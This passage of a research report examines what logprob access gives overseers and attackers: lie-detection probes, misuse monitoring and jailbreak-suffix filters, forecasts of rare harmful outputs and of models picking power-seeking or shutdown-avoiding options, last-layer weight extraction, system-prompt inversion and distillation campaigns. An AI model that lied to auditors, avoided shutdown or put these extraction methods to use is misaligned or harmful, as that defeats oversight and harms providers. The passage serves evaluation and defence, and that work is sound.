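The scores in the table are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. An auditor rarely knows in advance what form a model's lies will take, so the researchers also tested the probes, without retraining, on three other kinds. In these, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question when the user states a harmful purpose, picks a wrong option on a hazardous question, or describes itself as the opposite of what it usually claims to be. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

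For two of the three models tested, wrong-option lies were easiest to detect with logprobs. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.41 with text to 0.57 with logprobs, then fell to 0.49 with all the hidden layers. Mistral's figures were 0.46, 0.56 and 0.47. Qwen reached 0.76 with logprobs and changed little with further access. The researchers suggest that the eight numbers describe the model's output in the same way across tasks, while hidden layers let a probe learn details of the particular lies it trained on. The replies in this test are also single letters, so their text carries little information.

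This is weak support for logprobs as a general lie detector, because 0.57 and 0.56 are barely better than guessing. On the other two kinds of lie, probes with full access beat probes with text alone on every model tested. Logprobs did have one advantage across the new kinds of lie, which was that going from 100 to 3,000 training conversations raised the average AUROC of probes with logprobs by 0.033 but lowered it by 0.015 to 0.028 for probes with hidden layers.

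All the probes may have partly detected the instruction to deceive instead of the lie. The researchers computed the probabilities and hidden-layer activations with the system prompt in place, so the instruction could have affected both. Auditors have more reason to worry about models that lie without such an instruction, and those models wouldn't show these effects.

### Misuse: the model's own probabilities and a classifier's score

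A company that watches for misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon or a scam, may use both the probability that the monitored model assigns to its own words and the score from a safety classifier. The classifier is a separate model that reads the conversation and rates how harmful it is. The two numbers are easy to confuse because classifiers built on language models often take their score from a token probability, such as that of the word "unsafe", so both may appear in the company's logs as logprobs (log probabilities). But the company can run the classifier itself with only the text of the conversation, so the provider of the monitored model doesn't have to expose token probabilities for this check.

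The monitored model's probabilities are a poor substitute for the classifier's score. A model that readily gives a harmful answer may assign high probability to every token in it, just as it does for a harmless one. The overseer still needs a classifier or a person to judge whether the answer is dangerous.

One older defence uses the token probabilities of the user's prompt. In 2023, researchers showed that adding computer-generated near-gibberish to a request that a model would normally refuse could make it comply. Language models give such text very low probability, so a filter can flag prompts whose average logprob is far below normal. Any small open model can compute that average, so the filter doesn't need token probabilities from the provider. The filter misses harmful requests written in ordinary prose, and it wrongly flags some legitimate but unusual text.

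Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording of a harmful question can change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had one model reword 309 such questions 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. A filter for unusual text would be unlikely to flag a fluent paraphrase.

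The monitored model's own probabilities could still reveal when it came close to giving a harmful answer. Suppose a model refuses a request, but gave a 3% probability to a first word that would have led to a harmful answer. The logprobs would show that about one in 33 identical requests would get that answer, which an overseer couldn't learn from the text of the refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose tracking the highest such probability in live use to measure how close a model is to misbehaving. They did not test this as a monitor, so the case for giving overseers access in order to catch misuse rests mostly on an untested idea.

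Overseers may separately ask for access to the provider's safety classifiers. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with this access would learn about the classifiers' weaknesses, and that this information could help an attacker if it leaked.

### Why sampling fails for rare behaviour

Low-probability behaviours matter because popular models answer so many requests. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would occur about 10,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion requests a day. An overseer who takes 100,000 samples has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and measuring its rate to within about 10% takes roughly 10 million samples.

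Small tests can make a model look much safer than it is. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Early work on estimating rare behaviour needed much more than token probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how often random inputs make a given token the model's top choice. It used tiny models with one to four layers so that the true rates could be established from 4.3 billion inputs. The methods then had to estimate rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion from about 65,000 runs. The main methods beat plain sampling, but they used the model's gradients or internal activations,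 which customers of a commercial API do not get.

### Reading a small probability directly

If an overseer knows which words to look for, and can supply them as a reply and get their logprobs back, one query is enough to find out how likely that reply is. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out that token probabilities multiply along a reply. A five-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 10% therefore has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

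*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to estimate the chance that a token appears anywhere in a reply. The estimate is the sum of the probabilities the model gives that token at each position, up to where the token first appears or the reply ends. This estimate is right on average, even if the model never writes the token. A single reply yields an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The paper uses these estimates as reference values for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

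An overseer who studies rare behaviour needs the probability of every possible next token, or an API that returns the logprob of any text the overseer supplies. A list of the 20 most likely tokens will not include one with a probability of one in a billion. Hallucination checks need less access because they work well with only the few most likely tokens.

### Forecasting from a few hundred prompts

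Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast how a model would behave across many more prompts than they had tested. They had a model generate prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. For every prompt, they directly computed the probability that the tested model would reply with one fixed harmful sentence, a calculation that takes a single pass through the model. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

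The forecast relies on the worst prompt's logprob, which tends to shrink towards zero by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest values in each test set. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a logprob of −13.8 (one in a million) and the worst of 1,000 has −11.5 (1 in 100,000), which is smaller by a factor of 1.2. The forecast is then −9.6 (about 1 in 15,000) for 10,000 prompts and −8.0 (about 1 in 3,000) for 100,000.

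On average, the forecasts for the worst prompt missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the values missed by 2.4, a factor of about 250. But 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of large misses must account for much of the average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts of how often prompts would pass a set level of danger had a smaller average error, about 0.8 orders of magnitude.

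Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a developer falsely confident. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found errors in both directions in tests on small models. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare event often find none and return an estimate of zero. A method that extrapolates from internal activations instead tends to overestimate. They suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, even if it is less accurate overall.

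A more basic problem is that the Anthropic forecasts concern one fixed sentence, while a model can give the same dangerous instructions in countless ways. Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 or more replies to each of 10,000 prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword indicating dangerous instructions. The forecasts remained accurate for these broader probabilities, which were much higher than those for a single sentence. But this check took at least a million sampled replies, while scoring one sentence takes one pass per prompt. The result also shows that the forecasting method can work without logprobs if the overseer can collect enough samples.

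The wording problem doesn't arise when the answer is a single choice. The same researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different system prompts, and measured the probability of the misaligned option. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where the misaligned option had stayed below 50% in testing, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. The researchers caution that a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in an open-ended task. All the forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which won't be true if attackers adapt.

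### Covering every harmful wording

Angell and colleagues criticize the fixed sentence as a handcrafted stand-in for the real risk. Their method estimates the probability that a model will give any harmful reply to a given prompt. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample replies from it, and have a classifier label each one. They then use the two models' token probabilities to weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 10,000 times more likely to write a reply, that reply counts as one ten-thousandth.

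The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The classifier can mislabel replies, and those errors carry over into the estimates. For the rarest behaviour, the comparison is unreliable because 10,000 plain samples don't measure such low rates precisely either.

Outside overseers could not use this method through a commercial API today, because making the unsafe version of the model requires access to its weights. The researchers suggest that later versions of the method might need only the ability to supply the start of a reply and see the output logits. For reasoning models, the calculation would also need the probability of the reasoning trace, which an overseer can't get if the provider hides the trace.

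### Estimates from text alone

Overseers can estimate the probability of some rare behaviour without access to token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a reply longer than 1,000 tokens, and one in ten of those produces a reply longer than 5,000, the probability of a reply longer than 5,000 tokens is 1 in 100. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to the ones that passed the last threshold, so it reaches very rare events with few queries. It produced estimates with as few as 200 queries, and the researchers ran it on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

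The method works only for behaviours that vary by degree. The researchers tested it on extremely long replies and, for the open models, on endless repetition. These waste computing power but aren't dangerous in the way weapon instructions are. The test prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers say the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They also had each model give only its most likely reply to each prompt, so the method can find unusual prompts that trigger a behaviour, but not a harmful reply that a model gives to an ordinary prompt once in 100,000 times.

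## What can outsiders extract about a model's structure from its probabilities?

Logprobs also carry information about a model's weights. In 2024, researchers used logprobs to find the hidden dimensions of five OpenAI models, and recovered the whole last layer of two of them for less than $20. Google and OpenAI then changed their APIs, and no later paper appears to report the same success against a current commercial model. Probabilities can also reveal hidden instructions in a prompt, though researchers have shown this mainly on small open models.

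### Why outputs reveal the hidden dimension

A model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than hidden dimensions, so its logits can't all vary independently. For example, a model might have four tokens, a hidden dimension of 2, and an output projection matrix with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2). The internal vector (1, 0) then gives logits of (1, 2, 3, −1), (0, 1) gives (3, 1, 4, 2), and (1, 1) gives their sum, (4, 3, 7, 1). Any internal vector (a, b) gives a times the first set of logits plus b times the second, so the logits vary in only two independent directions.

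In every output, the third logit equals the first plus the second, and the fourth equals the first minus the second, so this model could never produce the list (1, 1, 1, 1). An outsider with ten varied outputs could find this pattern without seeing the matrix. They would see that two of the outputs are enough to build the other eight, and could conclude that the hidden dimension is 2.

Carlini and colleagues first made this count on open models, where they could check the answer. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, each new output added an independent direction until there were about 2,048. Further outputs added only rounding error, which was small enough to distinguish from a new direction. For five of the six open models they tested, the count was within one of the true dimension. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model effectively uses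 only 757 of its dimensions.

Counting a model's hidden dimensions requires logits for more tokens than there are dimensions, which means thousands of numbers for each output. A list of the 20 most likely tokens doesn't provide enough. The commercial APIs were vulnerable because they also offered logit bias, a setting that lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely.

### Recovering the last layer "up to symmetries"

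The same outputs also reveal the output projection matrix, but outsiders can't remove all the ambiguity about its entries. Suppose the provider of the four-token model doubled the first column of its matrix, giving rows of (2, 3), (4, 1), (6, 4) and (−2, 2), and halved the first entry of every internal vector. The internal vector (1, 1) would become (0.5, 1), and the logits would still be (4, 3, 7, 1). Both versions produce the same outputs, so outsiders can't tell from the outputs which one the provider runs.

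"Up to symmetries" means that the outsider recovers the matrix except for changes of this kind. The result is the true matrix multiplied by an unknown square matrix with one row and one column per hidden dimension. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the unknown matrix has about 17 million entries, compared with 131 million weights in the layer. The recovered matrix still shows relations between tokens. In both versions of the toy matrix, for example, the third row is the sum of the first two.

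An outsider could narrow the ambiguity further, but doing so would take a lot of resources. Most models scale the internal vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. In two dimensions, all the internal vectors therefore lie on a circle, which the matrix stretches into an ellipse. (If the fixed length were 1, the toy model could no longer produce (4, 3, 7, 1), only the same list scaled down by about 0.71.) The shape of the ellipse determines the matrix up to a rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns.

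*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates the cost of extracting such a signature at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. The necessary outputs would cost about $1,000 for Babbage-002, a small model, $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4-turbo's prices. Computation is an even bigger obstacle, because doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the work by 64. By a rough extrapolation, the 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors. The researchers tested the method only on small models, and compared the recovered values with the true ones on a model with one million parameters.

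Outsiders can't recover the remaining rotation, however many outputs they collect, because rotating the internal vectors and the matrix together leaves every output unchanged (Khilar, 2026, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*).

### Results on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five models that the company was selling on 1 January 2024. The table gives their figures, with costs rounded up.

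| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 (chat) | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. To protect the weights, the researchers recovered the matrix only for Ada and Babbage, not for the other three models. The often-quoted figure of $2,000 for GPT-3.5's matrix is therefore a projection, and it applies to the instruct version, not the more expensive chat version. Finlayson and colleagues, who discovered the same weakness independently, did publish an estimate of about 4,600 for GPT-3.5-turbo's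 dimension.

The recovered weights were close to the real ones. After allowing for the symmetries, the typical error was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. For comparison, randomly initialized weights would be off by about 0.02 on the open models.

### Disclosure and defences

Carlini and colleagues thought of the method in 2020, but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial APIs. That December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable and several others. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers then published their paper, having already deleted the data they extracted from OpenAI's models.

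Both companies restricted requests that combine logprobs with logit bias, which makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. The researchers estimated that having both features makes the attack about ten times cheaper, so the restriction might raise the estimated cost for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct from $2,000 to $20,000, which a rival company could easily afford. Anthropic's models were never vulnerable to this attack because its API had no logit bias.

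The researchers suggested other defences. A provider could remove logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, but some customers use the setting to keep a model's output in a required format. Adding noise to the logits would also work, though it can make the model less useful. A provider could also disguise the hidden dimension by padding the last layer. The researchers did this to GPT-2 Small, which then appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

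The 2024 results are now mainly historical. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that major models no longer accept the specific queries the attack relied on. Later extraction papers have used open or toy models. The latest of them, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026), recovered a small open model's last layer without any returned probabilities, so withholding logprobs is not a complete defence. A company that extracted a rival's last layer would have no reason to announce it, so the absence of published successes is only limited evidence that there have been none.

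Overseers' methods need different kinds of access. A provider could support hallucination checks, which don't use logit bias, while refusing the combination of logit bias and token probabilities that made the 2024 attack cheap. Estimates of rare behaviour are harder to support, because anyone who had the necessary access through a public API could also collect enough probabilities to recover the model's last layer.

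### Recovering hidden prompts

Companies that build on a model usually put private instructions, called a system message, before the user's text. These instructions affect every probability that follows, including those of thousands of tokens the model will almost certainly never write. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) swapped one word for a synonym in 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the probabilities of the next token. When the swap was far back in the text, the probabilities of the likely tokens barely changed, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones.

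They then trained a second model on about 2.3 million example prompts to convert a full list of next-token probabilities back into the prompt that produced it. On prompts it had not seen, it recovered 27% word for word from Llama 2 7B's probabilities and 23% from the chat version's. Inexact reconstructions often reveal information about the prompt too. For example, a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* came back as one about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, with the same structure but the wrong names.

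*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities at up to 64 successive positions in the reply instead of one. Because of the small subspace, a few thousand probabilities at each position carry the same information as the full list, so the recovery model can process many positions at once. The table shows the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly.

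| Model | Type of prompt | Morris and colleagues | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Similar to the training prompts | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Requests for code | 8.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Conversations testing helpfulness and harmlessness | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | Similar to the training prompts | Not tested | 32.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | Requests for code | Not tested | 21.6% |
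| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | Conversations testing helpfulness and harmlessness | Not tested | 5.1% |

The figures for Llama 3 may be lower because its post-training was more thorough, which Nazir and colleagues suspect makes a model less likely to echo its prompt.

These rates overstate the danger to a company's private instructions, partly because system messages were much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. Nazir and colleagues scored the overlap between recovered and true tokens on a scale from 0 to 100. On Llama 2 Chat, the score was 89 for ordinary prompts but only 38 and 34 for two collections of system messages. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised these scores to 51 and 44, which is enough to reveal the topic and some of the wording. Morris and colleagues also capped prompts at 64 tokens in their experiments, while many commercial system messages are far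 longer.

The attacker also needs a recovery model trained for the model under attack. Nazir and colleagues trained one on Llama 2 7B, and its overlap score was 38 when they applied it to Mistral 7B, well below the 61 of an earlier method that uses only text. Neither study recovered prompts from a commercial model.

Short lists of probabilities appear to protect the exact wording of the input. Morris and colleagues found that their model recovered it poorly until it received almost the entire list, so the 5 or 20 logprobs that APIs usually return would be of little use to it. However, *What do your logits know?* (2026) simulated an API that exposes only the top 20 logits and found that simple classifiers could still identify many attributes of the input. They did better than chance with as few as 100 training examples.

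Hiding probabilities doesn't make prompts safe either. In tests by Nazir and colleagues, the text-only method exactly recovered 21% of ordinary prompts to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 51% for their own method, which uses probabilities. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, used only the text of a single reply to recover 65% of short prompts to a chat model with 0.6 billion parameters. The rate fell to 17% for Llama 2 7B Chat, and exact recovery was much weaker still for GPT-4o. Probabilities therefore make prompt recovery more accurate, at least on the one model where both kinds of method were tested in the same way, but a company that needs to keep its instructions secret can't rely on the provider withholding probabilities.

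This attack becomes a risk when probabilities reach someone who isn't supposed to see the prompt. For example, a company might remove its users' messages from logs before giving them to an auditor, but full probabilities in those logs could allow the auditor to reconstruct some of the messages. A provider that sends probabilities only to the company doesn't expose the company's system message to anyone new, because the company already knows it and its customers normally see only the text of the replies.

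### What one layer gives away

A model's hidden dimension gives a rough indication of its size. LLaMA 7B and Pythia-6.9B both have a hidden dimension of 4,096, while LLaMA 65B has 8,192. A rival could use this figure to guess roughly how many parameters a model has, and so what it costs to run, or to tell whether a new release is larger than the last one. The guess would be imprecise, because LLaMA 65B has about nine times as many parameters as LLaMA 7B with only twice the hidden dimension, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, can have many more parameters at the same hidden dimension.

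The output projection matrix is a small part of the model, about 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B and 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. The other layers perform nearly all the computation that turns a prompt into an internal vector, so someone who has only the last layer cannot generate text. The matrix contains no training data and no description of how the developer trained the model. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of extracting it. They suggest that it might help with other attacks, or show whether a provider's fine-tuning service changes the last layer, but they didn't test either idea.

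Full probabilities also reveal the internal vector behind each token. Nazir and colleagues prove that anyone with the full list can compute this vector, up to the same kind of ambiguity as the matrix. The boundary between grey-box and white-box access is therefore less sharp than the labels suggest. This could help overseers as well as rivals. In the lie-detection tests by Goyal and colleagues, detectors improved much more when given the last hidden layer than when given logprobs. An auditor with full probabilities might get some of that improvement by reconstructing the hidden layer's activations, but the study tested only real ones.

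### The layers below

The attack works only on the last layer because that layer just multiplies and adds. The layers beneath it also apply nonlinear functions, so their outputs don't combine as simply as the logits in the toy example. Carlini and colleagues say that a direct extension to the whole model is "probably not" possible, since even one nonlinear step would break it.

Khilar argues that no technique could recover all of a model's weights from its outputs. In a toy model with 64 hidden dimensions, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix just below the last layer could change without altering any output, so an outsider could not determine them. The proportion is so high partly because the toy's inputs used only 8 of the 64 dimensions, and a real model's inputs may use far more of its weights. Someone who wants a working copy also doesn't need the weights that never affect the output.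 The argument therefore suggests that outsiders can't recover the exact weights, but it doesn't rule out copying the model's behaviour.

Theoretical work has made some progress on recovering weights below the last layer. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how an outsider could query a simplified model to learn the weights of its attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens. The paper says the result has no immediate implications.

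Copying a model's behaviour without its weights is a more promising line of research. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that a version of the pattern in the four-token example extends to longer text. They arranged logits in a table with a row for each prompt and columns for many possible continuations. In a wide range of models, each row was close to a weighted sum of a limited number of other rows. They could also generate a reply to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

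A second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), proves that an outsider with access to logits could learn to imitate any model that follows this pattern closely enough, in time that doesn't grow exponentially with the model's size. But the proof assumes that the approximation improves quickly as rows are added to the sum. In OLMo2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the error shrank so slowly that halving it would take about 1,000 times as many rows. The paper also tests a simplified version of the algorithm on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The copy produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

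## Do token probabilities make a model easier to copy?

A rival can copy much of what a model does, without recovering its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and the original model is called the teacher and the copy the student. Developers who distill their own models have found that token probabilities make the process more efficient. But the best-documented distillation campaign of 2026 used only text, and the companies that report such campaigns worry most about the text of a model's reasoning. It is still unclear how much a list of 5 or 20 logprobs would help someone copy a frontier model.

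### What probabilities add to each example

A developer distils from text by sending the teacher many prompts, saving the replies and training the student to write them. Toner (2026) uses the word in this sense in testimony to the US Senate. At each position in a reply, training makes the teacher's token more likely and every other token less likely. A developer distils from probabilities by training the student to match the teacher's whole list of token probabilities at each position instead.

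The toy model from the first section gave Canberra a probability of 0.67, Sydney 0.24 and Melbourne 0.09. Suppose an untrained student model gives each city one third. Training adjusts each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the target probability and the student's, which gives these corrections.

| Token | Teacher writes "Canberra" | Teacher writes "Melbourne" | Teacher returns probabilities |
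|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.67 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Sydney | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.09 |
| Melbourne | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.24 |

If the teacher writes "Canberra", the student learns that the other two cities are wrong, but not that Sydney is the more plausible mistake. About one time in eleven, the teacher writes "Melbourne", and training on that answer moves the student's probabilities in the wrong direction. Training on the teacher's probabilities gives the student the right correction from a single example.

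Averaged over many sampled replies, though, training on text corrects the student exactly as training on probabilities does. If the teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, training on a written token y minimizes −log q(y), and training on probabilities minimizes −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. The second loss is the average of the first when the teacher draws y from p. A copier could therefore learn the same thing from text with enough queries, but would need fewer with probabilities.

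The saving from seeing token probabilities is largest where several continuations are plausible. If the teacher gives the next token a probability of 99.9%, the text alone conveys nearly everything the probabilities would. Many tokens in code and worked calculations are like this, because the earlier text almost determines them.

A rival also has to deal with mismatched vocabularies. If the teacher treats "Canberra" as one token and the student splits it into "Can" and "berra", their lists of probabilities can't be compared directly. Developers can convert between vocabularies approximately, but they don't need to if they train the student only on the teacher's text.

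### How large the gain is

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave an early measurement in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A speech-recognition model trained on a full dataset with ordinary labels classified 58.9% of short slices of test audio correctly. A model trained with ordinary labels on only 3% of the data classified 44.5% correctly, while one trained on the same 3% using the first model's probabilities reached 57.0%.

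Google found that training on a larger model's probabilities improved language models too. Its technical report on Gemma 2 (2024) compares two models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The one trained on the probabilities averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the one trained on the text alone.

Both comparisons probably overstate how much probabilities would help someone copy a model. The student models without probabilities trained on ordinary data, but a copier without probabilities could still train on text the teacher model generated, which is usually better.

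Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test closer to the choice a copier would face. Alibaba first trained a student model with 8 billion parameters on text from larger Qwen models, after which it solved 55.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. The student then wrote its own answers and was trained to match a larger model's probabilities for them, which raised its score to 74.4%. When Alibaba instead trained the same student with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces its correct answers, the score rose only to 67.6% and the training used about ten times as much computing time. The comparison doesn't include a student that simply received more of the larger models' text, so it doesn't isolate the value of the probabilities.

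This method also requires the teacher to return probabilities for text that the student generated, which an API can't do if it gives logprobs only for its own model's replies. But evaluators need the same access for standard multiple-choice tests and for estimating rare behaviour. On this evidence, logprobs for supplied text are more useful than logprobs for the model's own replies, both to evaluators and to anyone trying to copy the model.

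A short list of the most likely tokens helps a copier less than the full list. If the top five tokens hold 90% of the probability and a developer rescales them to add up to 1, the student learns that a token with a true probability of 45% has 50%, and that every token outside the list is impossible. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the worse performance of students trained on such lists to this distortion. In its experiments, with students of 300 million to 3 billion parameters, a random selection of tokens drawn in proportion to the teacher's probabilities worked about as well as the full list.

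Token probabilities might give a copier less of an advantage if the copied model is later trained with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a small student model on text that the teacher model's owner had deliberately degraded. It initially did worse than a student trained on normal text. After both went through reinforcement learning, the gap almost vanished, unless the degradation was so heavy that the teacher itself had become very poor. They argue that a capable copier would probably add this stage, since distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either one alone, but the training methods used in real copying campaigns are unknown. The experiment didn't test whether reinforcement learning also shrinks the advantage from token probabilities.

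### A copy of a six-layer model

In *Clone What You Can't Steal* (2025), Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues used the logits of a six-layer teacher model to recover its last layer, the output projection matrix, then trained the layers beneath it to imitate the teacher (distillation). This took fewer than 10,000 queries and less than 24 hours of processor time. A six-layer student reproduced 97.6% of the geometry of the teacher's internal vectors, by the researchers' measure, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 7.3% higher than the teacher's.

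The result has little bearing on frontier models. LLaMA 65B, from 2023, already had 80 layers. A student that predicts ordinary text about as well as a tiny teacher may still fall far short of a large teacher at fixing software or proving theorems. The first step also relies on the kind of access that Google and OpenAI restricted in 2024. The figures compare the student with its teacher, so they don't show how much worse a student trained only on text would have been. The paper does show that the two techniques work together cheaply at a small scale.

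### The campaigns reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's API does not return token probabilities, so any distillation relied on text alone.

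The prompts concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. Some prompts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It describes this evidence but does not publish it.

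In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*, 2026).

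The widest accusation came in September from three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew. According to the advisory, the companies buy access through resellers and spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. Its three main recommendations don't include withholding token probabilities; they are to detect such campaigns, subtly alter the replies to suspected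 distillers and share intelligence.

Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but that wouldn't fit their own dates for the distillation. The mistake doesn't refute the general charge, for which Anthropic gives separate evidence, but it is a reason for caution about which models DeepSeek used to train which of its own.

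DeepSeek has denied an earlier form of the accusation. During peer review of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company's researchers told referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained its base model on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. Javaheri and colleagues describe the early allegations as rebutted and note that they resurfaced in 2026. Neither side's account is independent, and outsiders can't check either without the companies' logs and training data.

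Distillation is also common and often legitimate. Anthropic notes that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese models with downloadable weights, and calls the use of closed APIs for distillation a long-standing grey area. The reported campaigns were adversarial because the models' owners had not allowed them. Toner describes them as a breach of the US companies' terms of service, which are a contract.

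### Why providers guard reasoning traces

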